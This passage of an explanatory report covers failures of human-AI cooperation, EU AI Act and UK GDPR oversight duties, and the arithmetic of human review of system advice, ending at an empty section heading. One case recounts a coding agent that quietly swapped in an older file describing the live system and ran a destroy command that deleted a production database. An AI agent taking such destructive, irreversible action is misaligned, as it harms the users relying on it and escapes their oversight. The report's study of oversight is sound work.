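# Configuring AI systems, training their operators and preventing failures of human-AI cooperation

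## What can go wrong when people and automated systems share a task

In human-AI cooperation, an automated system does part of a task, and a person decides, supervises or stands ready to take over. Hospitals, airlines, armed forces and software companies all depend on it. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, took up the subject decades before modern AI, mainly in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Much of their work concerns failures in which the system works roughly as its maker intended and the person is competent, but the two together still produce a bad result.

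Such a failure happened at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, on 20 October 2025. The school district uses Omnilert, software that searches security-camera images for guns. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *Staff and Community Update* (2025), Omnilert issued an alert at 7:04 p.m., and the safety staff who reviewed it cancelled it within two minutes. At 7:17 the principal, unaware of the cancellation, reported the alert to the police officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct. Police arrived at 7:23 and drew their guns on a student who had been holding a bag of chips. School officials said Omnilert had worked as intended. According to The Baltimore Banner, the state's inspector general for education later found that the principal had opened the alert from a text message and enlarged the picture, and that a user who zooms in on a phone can overlook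 the cancellation message.

The school district was the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system in its own work. The company that makes Omnilert is the provider, which builds or sells the system. An operator is a person who works with or supervises the system, though the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, uses the word more widely to cover providers, deployers and others. Configuration means the settings a deployer chooses: thresholds, alerts, permissions, defaults, inputs, software version and fallback. One such setting was the list of people whose phones received Omnilert's alerts. Human oversight means the arrangements by which people monitor a system and can correct, override or stop it. The district had trained staff who could cancel an alert, and they did so.

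### Four ways of dividing the work

The failures a deployer should expect depend a good deal on who acts and who checks.

Often the system advises and a person decides, at least formally. For example, a prescribing program warns of an overdose, and the doctor heeds or dismisses the warning. The danger is that the person gives the advice too much or too little weight.

In other work, the system acts and a person monitors it, with nothing else to do for most of the shift. For example, an autopilot holds an aircraft's altitude while the pilot watches, or an automatic controller runs a chemical process while an operator watches the displays.

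AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks by taking actions such as running commands or editing files, have introduced another arrangement. Many of them pause for a person's permission before a risky step, but the person may approve simply by not objecting. Alexey Grigorev, who runs online courses in data engineering, described his own experience of this in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, published under the name alexeyondata. In February 2026 he was using a coding agent to remove duplicate cloud resources. The agent announced that it would run a "destroy" command because that would be cleaner than deleting them one at a time. This looked logical to him, and he let it run. He had not noticed that the agent had swapped in an older file describing his live system, so the command deleted that system, including a database with two and a half years of students' work.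 The cloud company recovered the database about a day later.

Finally, a system may hand control back. When an autopilot disconnects or a self-driving car reaches conditions it cannot handle, a person who was watching must act, perhaps within seconds.

### Following the machine too far

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's cues, or on the absence of a cue, instead of checking other evidence. It leads to commission errors and omission errors. A commission error is acting on wrong automated advice, as when a pilot follows an automated checklist and shuts down a healthy engine although the cockpit instruments contradict the checklist. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) gives the example of an aircraft that drifts from its altitude under autopilot.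 No alert sounds, and the pilot fails to see that the altimeter and the flight plan disagree. Commission errors require a proposal to accept, so they arise mostly where a system gives advice or an agent asks for approval. Omission errors arise when people monitor a system, and also when they use advisory software that alerts only when it finds something, since they come to treat the lack of an alert as an all-clear.

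A nurse in San Francisco made a commission error with a barcode scanner. GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016) recounts that she had 39 tablets of the antibiotic Septra to give to a 16-year-old patient. The dose seemed large, and she thought of asking the head nurse, who was busy. She scanned the barcode on the first tablet instead, and the scanner confirmed the dose of 39. She gave him all of them. Hours later he had a seizure and stopped breathing, though he survived.

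Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish a weak and a strong form of automation bias. In the weak form, people follow a cue without checking contrary evidence that is easily available. In the strong form, they are aware of the contrary evidence and follow the cue anyway. The nurse's case is closer to the strong form, since she could see the half cup of pills in front of her. Better information on her screen might therefore have changed little, while a rule that any doubt about a dose goes to a pharmacist might have stopped her.

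They also count an error as automation bias only if contrary evidence was available, and they exclude errors forced by an unreasonable workload. The Kenwood principal's case is hard to classify by these criteria. The cancellation had gone out, but the view on the phone could hide it, and the principal had tried to reach the safety staff. Calling this bias would blame the principal for what looks more like a configuration fault.

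Complacency is checking an automated system less often than its reliability warrants. An operator who ought to look at a display every few minutes but looks once an hour is complacent even on a day when nothing fails. Automation bias, by contrast, concerns how a person responds to a particular cue or its absence. The two overlap, since Jovchevski and colleagues think that weak automation bias resembles complacency, and either can lead to an omission error. Complacency is common where a system acts and a person monitors it. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) cites the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after its automated navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground.

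### Rejected advice, lost attention and lost skill

Under-reliance is rejecting or not using a system when it is right. Lee and See mention paper-mill operators who refused to use automated controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit. This can happen whenever a person is able to refuse what a system offers, especially when the system gives advice. The same person can also over-rely and under-rely on the same system. Grigorev rejected his agent's sound recommendation to keep his two projects' infrastructure separate because combining it would save perhaps five to ten dollars a month, and he later let the agent's ruinous recommendation through.

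Alert fatigue occurs when people respond less to alerts because there are many and most are false or unimportant. Advisory systems are prone to causing it. In the Septra case, software warned both the doctor and the pharmacist of an overdose, and both dismissed the warning. Wachter, a physician at the same hospital, reports in *What Are the Dangers of Alert Fatigue?* that its doctors received 30,000 such alerts a month and its pharmacists 160,000. Approval fatigue is the equivalent for agents, in which people scrutinize an agent's requests for permission less as the requests multiply. For example, a developer might read the first ten requests but approve the fiftieth without reading it. The work of overseeing agents may itself weaken the judgement needed to do it.

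The out-of-the-loop problem is the difficulty of stepping in after a period of passive monitoring. It can arise in any system that hands control back to a person. For example, a driver who has been watching a car steer itself must work out where the other cars are before taking over.

Mode confusion is a false belief about which mode the automation is in or what it will do next. Handovers make it more likely, because a person may think the automation is still in control when it has disengaged. Modes that look alike also make it more likely, even in an ordinary on-screen form. The Septra overdose began with mode confusion when the doctor entered a dose in milligrams without realising that the screen was in milligrams per kilogram of body weight.

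Deskilling is the loss of the ability to do a task unaided after relying on automation. For example, a pilot who seldom flies by hand may come to do it less smoothly. Monitoring leads to deskilling most directly, because an operator who only watches the system gets no practice at the task. The loss may go unnoticed until the system returns control to the operator or breaks down.

### The ironies of automation

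Much of this list goes back to *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about process plants with some examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge defines an irony as a combination of circumstances whose result is the direct opposite of what one might expect. Designers automate because they regard the operator as unreliable, but their own errors can be a major source of operating problems. The operator is also left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer could not think how to automate. In practice, these are monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails, and Bainbridge argued that automation undermines people's ability to do either.

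Taking over from an automated system requires manual skill, which fades without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may now be an inexperienced one. It also requires knowledge of the process, and people retrieve knowledge well only if they use it often. Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" (1983) reported a concern that automated plants depended on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Operators also need to know the current state of the plant. Manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who must act at once has no time for this. Worst of all, people take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more than the usual skill even though lack of practice has left them with less.

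Monitoring is no easier, according to Bainbridge. Even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Automatic alarms are therefore needed to detect problems, but it is then unclear who will notice when the alarm system fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if a plant uses a computer because human judgement is not good enough for a decision, it makes little sense to have a human judge the computer's decisions. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", in which the operator can check only whether the decisions look acceptable.

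The most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because people seldom have to intervene and so learn the least from their daily work.

Bainbridge's paper is an argument based on other people's studies and examples from industry, and it applies more strongly to some tasks than others. She recommended automatic shutdown for processes that can be stopped simply and cheaply, so that nobody has to take over. The ironies she described become a problem when the process can't be stopped, as with an aircraft in flight.

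### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley gave the field much of its vocabulary. They defined use as an operator voluntarily switching automation on or off. Misuse is over-reliance on automation, which leads to monitoring failures and biased decisions; the term does not imply malice. Disuse is neglect or underuse. Abuse is automating a function, or introducing automation at work, without due regard for the consequences for human performance. Later writers adopted the terms misuse and disuse in particular. *A Framework of Automation Use*, a 2001 US Army report by Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, starts from the observation that operators often do both.

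Automation bias and complacency are forms of misuse, while under-reliance and much of alert fatigue are forms of disuse. Abuse involves the deployer, because designers and managers commit it. It leaves the operator's role as a by-product of the automation, much like the leftover tasks Bainbridge describes. Parasuraman and Riley add that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse. An operator who trusts the system blindly or switches it off may therefore be reacting to an earlier decision by a designer or manager.

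### Why settings, training and job design depend on one another

Parasuraman and Riley trace disuse mostly to false alarms, and they often trace false alarms to neglect of the base rate, which is how often the event occurs. A system raises an alert when the evidence reaches a set threshold. If the event is rare and the threshold is low, most alerts will be false, even when the detector is good. Operators learn this from experience, and dismissing alerts quickly becomes a reasonable response. They cannot identify the true alerts without checking, and checking every alert would use up the time the system is meant to save. Training operators to take each alert seriously cannot fix this problem, because it does not change the share of alerts that are false.

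The Banner reports that fewer than 1% of the thousands of Omnilert alerts in Baltimore County since 2023 called for contacting the police. Such a sensitive setting may be defensible for a weapon detector, since people could die if it misses a gun, but only if someone has the time and the duty to review each alert. The district had given safety staff that duty, but it also sent the alerts to other administrators for what it called "awareness purposes", and one of them acted on an alert. Besides regular training, which alone would not have fixed the misleading text message, the inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts and switching from text messages to the Omnilert app, so that everyone sees an alert in the same format.

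The Septra overdose involved settings, training and job design. In *The Doctor*, a chapter of his book *The Digital Doctor*, Wachter writes that the resident who placed the order had taken the required 10 hours of computer training and knew the software from medical school. But the software was set to issue alerts even for Tylenol every four hours for a feverish child. These settings led colleagues to give her advice that outweighed her official training. According to the patient-safety primer *Alert Fatigue*, they told her to "just ignore the alerts".

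Two hospital rules had also conflicted, according to a passage of Wachter's quoted on the blog Isegoria. One required the order to be based on body weight, while the other meant that the pharmacist needed the doctor to re-enter it in plain milligrams. The doctor typed "160", but the form was still set to milligrams per kilogram, so the order became 38½ tablets instead of one. It then went to a robot that packs pills. In an excerpt on Nicholas Carr's blog Rough Type, a pharmacist told Wachter that the hospital had stopped having a pharmacist check the robot's work because the robot was so accurate. The robot packed exactly what the order specified, and the nurse was the only check left. She had doubts about the order, but the sealed, barcoded package seemed to resolve them.

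More classroom training would probably not have saved the patient, and Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) that training cannot prevent automation bias. Operators still need training even when the system is configured well. An operator who does not know the alert threshold cannot judge how far to rely on the absence of an alert, and a software update that moves the threshold makes earlier training out of date. Tong (2026) recounts in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* that the computing pioneer Douglas Engelbart was already treating tools, working methods and training by 1962 as parts of one system that people must develop together.

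Cognitive forcing, a common countermeasure, makes people think before accepting advice, for example by having them record their own answer first. A seeded error is a known error that the deployer places in the work to test whether the operator catches it. Healthy cooperation can also produce some of the visible signs of failure. Operators who accept nearly everything from a nearly perfect system are doing their job, so high acceptance is worrying only if it stays high when the system is wrong.

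| Failure | Visible sign | Usual countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Commission error | Operators accept wrong advice about as readily as right advice | Cognitive forcing; contrary evidence shown beside the advice |
| Omission error | Missed problems cluster where the system raised no flag | Independent checks on a sample of unflagged cases |
| Complacency | Long gaps between checks; seeded errors go unnoticed | Seeded errors with feedback; shorter spells of monitoring |
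| Under-reliance | Operators override advice that proves right, or switch the system off | Fewer false alarms; feedback on the system's record |
| Alert fatigue | Operators dismiss nearly all alerts within moments, true ones included | Removal of useless alerts; a better threshold |
| Approval fatigue | Operators grant nearly every request, faster and faster | Fewer requests; hard limits on destructive actions |
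| Out-of-the-loop problem | Slow or wrong first actions after a handover | Earlier warning; spells of active control |
| Mode confusion | Surprise at what the system does; inputs that suit another mode | Fewer modes; a plain display of the current one |
| Deskilling | Poor performance when the system is unavailable | Regular unaided practice |

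## What the law requires of organisations that deploy AI

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose, and its rules on human oversight apply to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use or because of the product it belongs to. Annex III lists the uses, in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement. Annex I lists the safety laws that cover the products, such as those on medical devices. The European Commission has estimated that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk, according to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025).

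The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act and came into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems and softened the duty on AI literacy. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows no change to Article 14, on human oversight, or to Article 26, on the duties of deployers.

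### Duties that already apply

Article 4 applies to every deployer, whatever the risk of its system, and concerns AI literacy, meaning the skills and knowledge people need to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities and risks. From February 2025, deployers had to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level" of AI literacy among their staff and others who use AI on their behalf. Since July 2026, they have had to take measures "to support the development" of AI literacy, but need not guarantee any specific level for any individual. The European Union explained the change in a recital, citing the burden on smaller companies and feedback that a strict obligation did not suit every kind of deployer.

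The new wording still requires deployers to take into account what their staff already know, the context of use and the people affected. A hospital that gave its radiologists and receptionists the same slides would struggle to show that it had done this. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), organisations will in practice need to document their training and awareness programmes but not certify each person's competence. An organisation could therefore comply even if its staff learned little.

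The Act's prohibitions have also applied since February 2025. One of them bars employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions from biometric data, such as images of their faces, except for medical or safety reasons. An employer would need such a reason to use software that monitors its operators for signs of boredom. Transparency duties under Article 50, some of which fall on deployers, took effect on 2 August 2026. The July amendments did not suspend any duty that already applied, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*.

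Deployers that handle personal data must also comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. In a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's highest court held that a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender's later decision depends decisively on it. This can be true even if an employee of the lender can decide otherwise. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a deployer could meet the AI Act's oversight duties and still make decisions that count as automated under the GDPR.

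### What the people overseeing a system must be able to do

Article 14 binds providers. They must supply a high-risk system in a way that enables the people assigned to oversee it to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of the possible tendency towards automation bias;
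- interpret the output correctly;
- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The provider can build oversight measures into the system or identify measures for the deployer to carry out. For example, the provider of a tool that ranks job applicants might build in a way to reopen a rejected application, and might tell employers to have a recruiter read some low-ranked applications in full.

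Article 14 sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people at a distance, for instance by their faces. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive this rule as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

Article 14 covers over-reliance but does not mention three other failures that human factors researchers describe: under-reliance, alert fatigue and deskilling.

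### What deployers of high-risk systems must do

Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions when using a high-risk system. Under Article 13, these instructions must give the system's intended purpose, its tested accuracy, known circumstances that could affect that accuracy, and the oversight measures the provider has identified. Where appropriate, they must also include specifications for the input data and describe how well the system performs for particular groups of people. A deployer needs much of this information to configure the system and plan its operators' training.

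The deployer must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The Act does not define these terms. Presumably, authority means that a reviewer can override the system without asking a manager first, and support means that the reviewer has enough time to do so. This duty is more demanding than the one in Article 4 because it concerns the competence of particular people. A general training programme would not excuse a deployer that assigned an unprepared reviewer to a high-risk system.

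But the duty covers only the people whom the deployer has assigned to oversight. If it had applied at Kenwood High School, it would have covered the safety staff who cancelled the gun alert, but perhaps not the principal, who received alerts only for information. Article 4 is wider, covering everyone who deals with the system's operation and use.

If the deployer controls the input data, it must make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose. The deployer must also monitor the system in operation. If it has reason to think the system may pose a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay, and suspend use. After a serious incident, such as a death or serious harm to health, it must immediately inform the provider first,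 and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The duty to suspend makes a fallback important, because an employer that can't process applications without its ranking tool will be slow to switch it off.

Article 26 also requires deployers to keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. Employers must tell workers' representatives and the affected workers before using a high-risk system at the workplace. Deployers of Annex III systems that make or help make decisions about people must inform those people. Under Article 27, public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and some lenders and insurers must assess the system's impact on fundamental rights before first use. They must describe in the assessment how they will carry out human oversight, and notify the authorities of the results.

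Configuring a system can make a deployer its provider, and providers have much heavier duties. Under Article 25 this happens if the deployer puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. An employer that set up a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants could become a provider this way. Moving an alert threshold within a range the provider planned for should not have this effect, since a modification is substantial only if the provider's original assessment did not foresee it. Once the high-risk duties begin, an addition made in July 2026 will require the original provider to tell the new one about known limitations and failure modes and give it access for testing. This obligation does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk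 one, so deployers should check for such a clause before they repurpose a system.

### When the high-risk duties begin

The high-risk duties, including those in Articles 14, 25 and 26, will apply to Annex III uses from 2 December 2027 and to Annex I products from 2 August 2028. The duties for Annex III uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

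The Act's high-risk rules largely exempt older systems. If a high-risk system was on the market before the relevant date, the rules apply to its provider and deployers only once its design changes significantly. A recital extends this exemption to later units of the same type and model. For example, if a vendor first sells a recruitment tool in early 2027 and an employer buys it in 2029 with the same design, the employer appears to have no duties under Article 26. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but the exemption has no end date for other deployers. It is unclear how much the exemption will help deployers in practice, since providers update software often and a deployer may not know which update counts as a significant change.

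### Who is responsible for automation bias

Laux and Ruschemeier believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They found nothing in the Act's legislative history to explain why it names only automation bias. Their main criticism is that the Act mentions automation bias only among the provider's obligations, although the bias occurs in the deployer's organisation. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, but the deployer controls workload, working environment, staff training and whom it holds accountable for decisions, all of which can affect the bias.

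They also worry that providers will try to meet the duty merely by giving notice, for instance by adding a warning about automation bias to the manual. Because the Act mentions only over-reliance, a provider could also go too far the other way and design its system to express doubt about its own output. Reviewers might then reject correct output, which would harm the deployer and the people affected.

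The text supports the criticism about naming, since Article 26 does not use the words "automation bias". But the deployer can still be responsible through the provider's instructions. Article 14 allows the provider to identify oversight measures for the deployer to implement, Article 13 requires the instructions to describe them, and Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the instructions. If the instructions for a recruitment tool limited each reviewer to a certain number of applications an hour, an employer that ignored the limit would breach Article 26. Article 26 leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources, but for the purpose of implementing the provider's measures.

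This route depends on the quality of the instructions. A provider may keep them vague because it doesn't know how many staff each customer has, and because strict demands could make its product harder to sell. Where the instructions are vague, only the requirement of competence, training and support remains. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that courts should read this requirement together with Article 14, so that deployers must also make their reviewers aware of automation bias, to the extent that deployers control its causes. This reading is plausible, though they present it as an interpretation, not as settled law.

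Even so, making operators aware of automation bias is a modest aim. The San Francisco nurse who gave 39 tablets doubted the dose but followed the scanner anyway. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, measures must reduce the bias and not merely inform people of it. They propose that the Act's forthcoming technical standards refer to the current state of research on human-AI interaction. They chose standards because they thought the Act was unlikely to be amended soon. An amendment came within a year, but it did not change the division of responsibility.

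In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights complains that large AI developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, who often have fewer resources and are not in the best position to identify risks. The committee and the two scholars still agree that responsibility should follow control. For automation bias, that principle places duties on both developers and deployers.

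### The United Kingdom's test of meaningful involvement

UK data-protection law ties human oversight to individual decisions. On 5 February 2026, Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR. The lawyer Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system with safeguards. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. If such a decision has significant effects, the organisation must inform the person concerned, let them make representations and challenge the decision, and provide human intervention on request. Some restrictions remain, for example on the use of sensitive data. A UK deployer can therefore choose between meaningfully involving a person in the decision and applying the safeguards.

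The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, set out what proper human involvement in automated decision-making (ADM) means in its draft guidance of 31 March 2026, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* The reviewer should assess each decision while they can still influence the outcome, and should have the discretion and authority to change it. They should have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks, and should take the relevant data into account. Spot checks are not enough, because the decisions that nobody checks remain solely automated.

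In *Meaningful human involvement*, the ICO applied this test to recruitment. Most of the employers it dealt with believed that they used their tools only to support decisions, but the evidence indicated that they used them to make decisions. In one case study, software marks candidates red, amber or green. The hiring manager has been trained to review every score, but concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO counts those rejections as solely automated. Under this test, training does not protect an employer whose managers do not follow it, and a single recruitment round can include both solely automated decisions and decisions with meaningful human involvement.

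*Task 5*, ICO guidance that predates the new articles, goes further than the AI Act on what training should cover. It advises organisations to teach reviewers about "automation-distrust bias" as well as over-reliance. It also notes that people may defer to a system because they fear blame for disagreeing with it, and recommends clear accountability alongside training.

The ICO put the March draft out for consultation and is keeping the previous version available until it finalises the new one, according to *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). The guidance will inform a statutory code of practice on AI, which seems still to have been pending in November 2026, when Privacy Laws & Business's *UK Report November 2026* included an article on what to expect from it. The ICO had already warned companies in October that they remain responsible for protecting personal data even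 when an AI agent acts autonomously, as Hodge (2026) reports in *Companies responsible for decisions made by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO*.

### Medical devices, machinery and aviation

Within the EU, an organisation's duties also depend on its sector. Medical devices are the simplest case, because the AI Act applies to them directly. A hospital that uses a high-risk AI device will have duties under Article 26 from August 2028. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where sector laws already give equivalent protection, and it may then limit certain articles of the Act, including Article 14 but not Article 26. This could reduce the manufacturer's oversight duties under the Act without changing the hospital's.

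Machinery moved out of this direct regime in July 2026. The Commission must instead add requirements for high-risk AI to machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect Article 14 and several other provider duties, but they need not reflect Article 26. A manufacturer will have to design an AI safety system for a factory press so that people can oversee it, but the AI Act will not require the factory to assign a competent person to oversee it. That duty would have to come from other law, such as rules on safety at work.

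Civil aviation follows a similar pattern, but the Commission's obligation is looser. When it adopts aviation rules on AI safety components, it must take the Act's design requirements into account, including Article 14, but the amendment sets no deadline. The amendment again leaves out the deployer's duties, so an airline's obligations to train and supervise the crews who work with such systems come from aviation law.

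### Records that would show compliance

The Act requires deployers to keep logs and requires some deployers to notify the authorities of an impact assessment. It does not specify how to prove compliance with most other duties, so deployers have to decide in advance what to record.

Automation bias is the hardest to prove or disprove. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that a single decision is rarely enough to establish it, and that re-running a case as an experiment would usually cost too much. They expect courts to rely on experts who examine the conditions of oversight, including what reviewers knew about the bias and how long they spent on each decision. A log showing that a recruiter rejected hundreds of candidates at two seconds each would count against the employer, however good its training records were.

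Reviewers should also record their reasons, because the right answer is often disputable. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a recruitment tool whose provider treats it as a sign of unfairness if one group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate. If ten men and ten women apply and the tool selects four men and three women, the women's rate is 75% of the men's. A reviewer might investigate and reasonably conclude that the selection was fair, or might accept the selection without thinking. Unless the reviewer recorded their reasons, a court could not tell which had happened.

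The table lists records that would be evidence of compliance with each duty. Apart from the logs and the impact assessment, these are suggestions based on the wording of the duties and on the ICO's advice to record how a person took part in each decision. The law requires deployers to keep logs for at least six months. They may want to keep them longer, where data-protection law allows it, because a dispute may begin after that.

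| Duty | Records |
|---|---|
| AI literacy (Article 4) | Training given, by role and system; notes on how it took account of prior knowledge and context |
| Following instructions (Article 26) | Each version of the provider's instructions; a dated history of settings and software versions, with reasons for changes |
| Competent oversight (Article 26) | Names of the people assigned; their training; written authority to override and stop the system; caseloads and staffing |
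| Awareness of automation bias (Article 14, read with Article 26) | What reviewers learned about over-reliance and the system's known errors; time spent on each decision; overrides and reasons |
| Input data (Article 26) | Comparison of local data with the provider's specifications, repeated when either changes |
| Monitoring, suspension and incidents (Article 26) | Dated reviews; reports to the provider and authorities; who suspended the system, when and why |
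| Logs (Article 26) | The automatic logs, for at least six months, in a form that links each output to the person's decision |
| Informing people (Article 26) | Copies of notices to workers, dated before first use, and to people affected by decisions |
| Impact assessment (Article 27) | The assessment, its updates and the notification to the authority |
| Meaningful involvement (UK GDPR) | For each decision, who reviewed it, what they considered and whether they could still change it |

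## Deciding what people should do and whether they can do it

Before assigning anyone to oversee a system, a deployer has to decide what counts as success. Researchers who tested AI advice on heart sounds have proposed two criteria: the person and system together should do better than the system alone, or they should never do worse than the person alone.

The same arrangement can pass one test and fail the other. Tong gives an example in which a system alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%. Working with the system raised people's accuracy by 14 points, but the system was more accurate alone.

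The criteria also call for different designs. A deployer who wants a person and a strong system together to beat the system alone would let the system's answer stand by default. People would override it only in the kinds of case where they have shown that they know better, since every correct answer they overturn makes the pair perform worse. A deployer who wants to make sure that advice never leaves people worse off would have them judge each case from the original evidence first, then treat the system's output as a prompt to look again. A radiologist who works this way keeps her good judgements when the system is wrong. She also keeps some of her mistakes when the system is right, so the pair may well perform worse than the system alone.

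*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows mathematically that an AI system's advice can make a person's decisions worse even when it is informative. More evidence would not hurt someone who weighed all of it correctly, but people may treat overlapping evidence as independent. If a doctor and a system both rely on the same blurred scan, their agreement adds little evidence, yet the doctor may take it as confirmation.

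In *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) argue that an organisation should keep a human-AI workflow only if it beats both the person alone and the system alone. This makes sense when the organisation is free to choose any of the three. Where the law or professional rules require a person to decide, the system cannot run alone, so the comparison with the unaided person matters more.

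### The accounting for a two-option decision

Suppose a decision has two options, such as approving or rejecting a claim, and a system recommends one of them. Let *p* be the share of cases in which the system is right, *a* the share of its correct advice that the person keeps, and *r* the share of its wrong advice that the person overrides. The final decision is right if the system is right and the person accepts its advice, which happens in *pa* of all cases. It is also right if the system is wrong and the person overrides it, which happens in (1 − *p*)*r* of all cases, because with two options the alternative to a wrong answer is the right one. So:

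joint accuracy = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*r*

The system alone scores *p*. Subtracting shows that the person improves on the system only if:

(1 − *p*)*r* > *p*(1 − *a*)

The left side is the share of decisions that the person corrects, and the right side is the share that the person spoils.

A system with *p* = 0.90 is right in 900 of 1,000 cases and wrong in 100. A reviewer who keeps 95% of the correct advice and catches 40% of the errors may look competent, but she corrects 40 decisions and spoils 45. Joint accuracy is 89.5%, slightly worse than the system alone. If she kept 97% of the correct advice, she would spoil only 27 decisions, and joint accuracy would be 91.3%.

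The condition becomes harder to meet as the system improves, because the person has fewer errors to fix and more correct answers to wrongly override. The table shows the largest share of correct advice that a person can override before the pair does worse than the system alone.

| System accuracy | If the person catches 40% of errors | If the person catches every error |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 13.3% | 33.3% |
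| 90% | 4.4% | 11.1% |
| 95% | 2.1% | 5.3% |
| 99% | 0.4% | 1.0% |

The person also has to be able to tell good advice from bad. If a system is right more than half the time, someone who accepts its correct and wrong advice equally often can at best match its accuracy, and only by accepting everything. Telling reviewers to override more often therefore helps only if most of the additional advice they override is wrong.

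The same formula can be used to compare the reviewer's accuracy with and without the system. If the reviewer who keeps 95% of the system's correct answers and catches 40% of its errors would be right 80% of the time on her own, then 89.5% with the system is a clear improvement. But if the system's accuracy dropped below about 73%, perhaps because it began to receive unfamiliar cases, and her habits stayed the same, she would do worse than she would alone. To rule this out, a deployer has to look at how people perform when the system is wrong, since an average over all cases can hide the problem.

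The formula treats all errors as equally bad. If letting a wrong answer through does ten times as much harm as overturning a right one, a reviewer who corrects 40 wrong decisions and overturns 45 right ones is well worth having. Deployers should weight each side of the condition by the harm involved. They should also lower the left side when a decision has more than two options, because a person can replace one wrong answer with another.

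### An experiment with used-car prices

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. All of them had experience buying or evaluating used cars. Each person saw 16 listings, with advice from OpenAI's GPT-5.1 that was right 75% of the time. People overrode correct advice in 20.8% of trials and wrong advice in 9.7%.

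These figures are shares of all trials. Correct advice made up 75% of trials, and people overrode 28% of it (20.8 ÷ 75). Wrong advice made up the other 25%, and people overrode 39% of it (9.7 ÷ 25), not 9.7%. Joint accuracy was 54.2% + 9.7%, or about 64%, which is 11 points below the accuracy of the advice alone. To match the advice alone while catching errors at the same rate, people could have overridden at most 13% of the correct advice.

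The 64% can fairly be called accuracy, because three independent car experts had set the right answer for each listing without seeing the advice. The 75% does not measure how well GPT-5.1 judges car prices, because the researchers chose three listings with correct advice for every one with wrong advice. Nobody judged the cars without advice, so the experiment cannot show whether the advice helped. Participants also received no feedback, so they could not learn how reliable the advice was.

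The researchers tried four displays. Joint accuracy was 61.8% when people saw only an overall recommendation and 66.9% when they also saw separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications, with explanations. The gain came from people keeping more of the correct advice (77.4%, up from 67.8%). They seemed to catch fewer errors (35.4%, down from 43.8%), though that difference could be chance. When the two separate assessments agreed, showing them cut the share of errors that people caught from 37.5% to 25.0%, even though agreement did not make the advice more likely to be correct in this experiment. Accepting more advice raised accuracy only because the advice was more accurate than people's own choices about when to follow it.

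### What reviews of human-AI combinations have found

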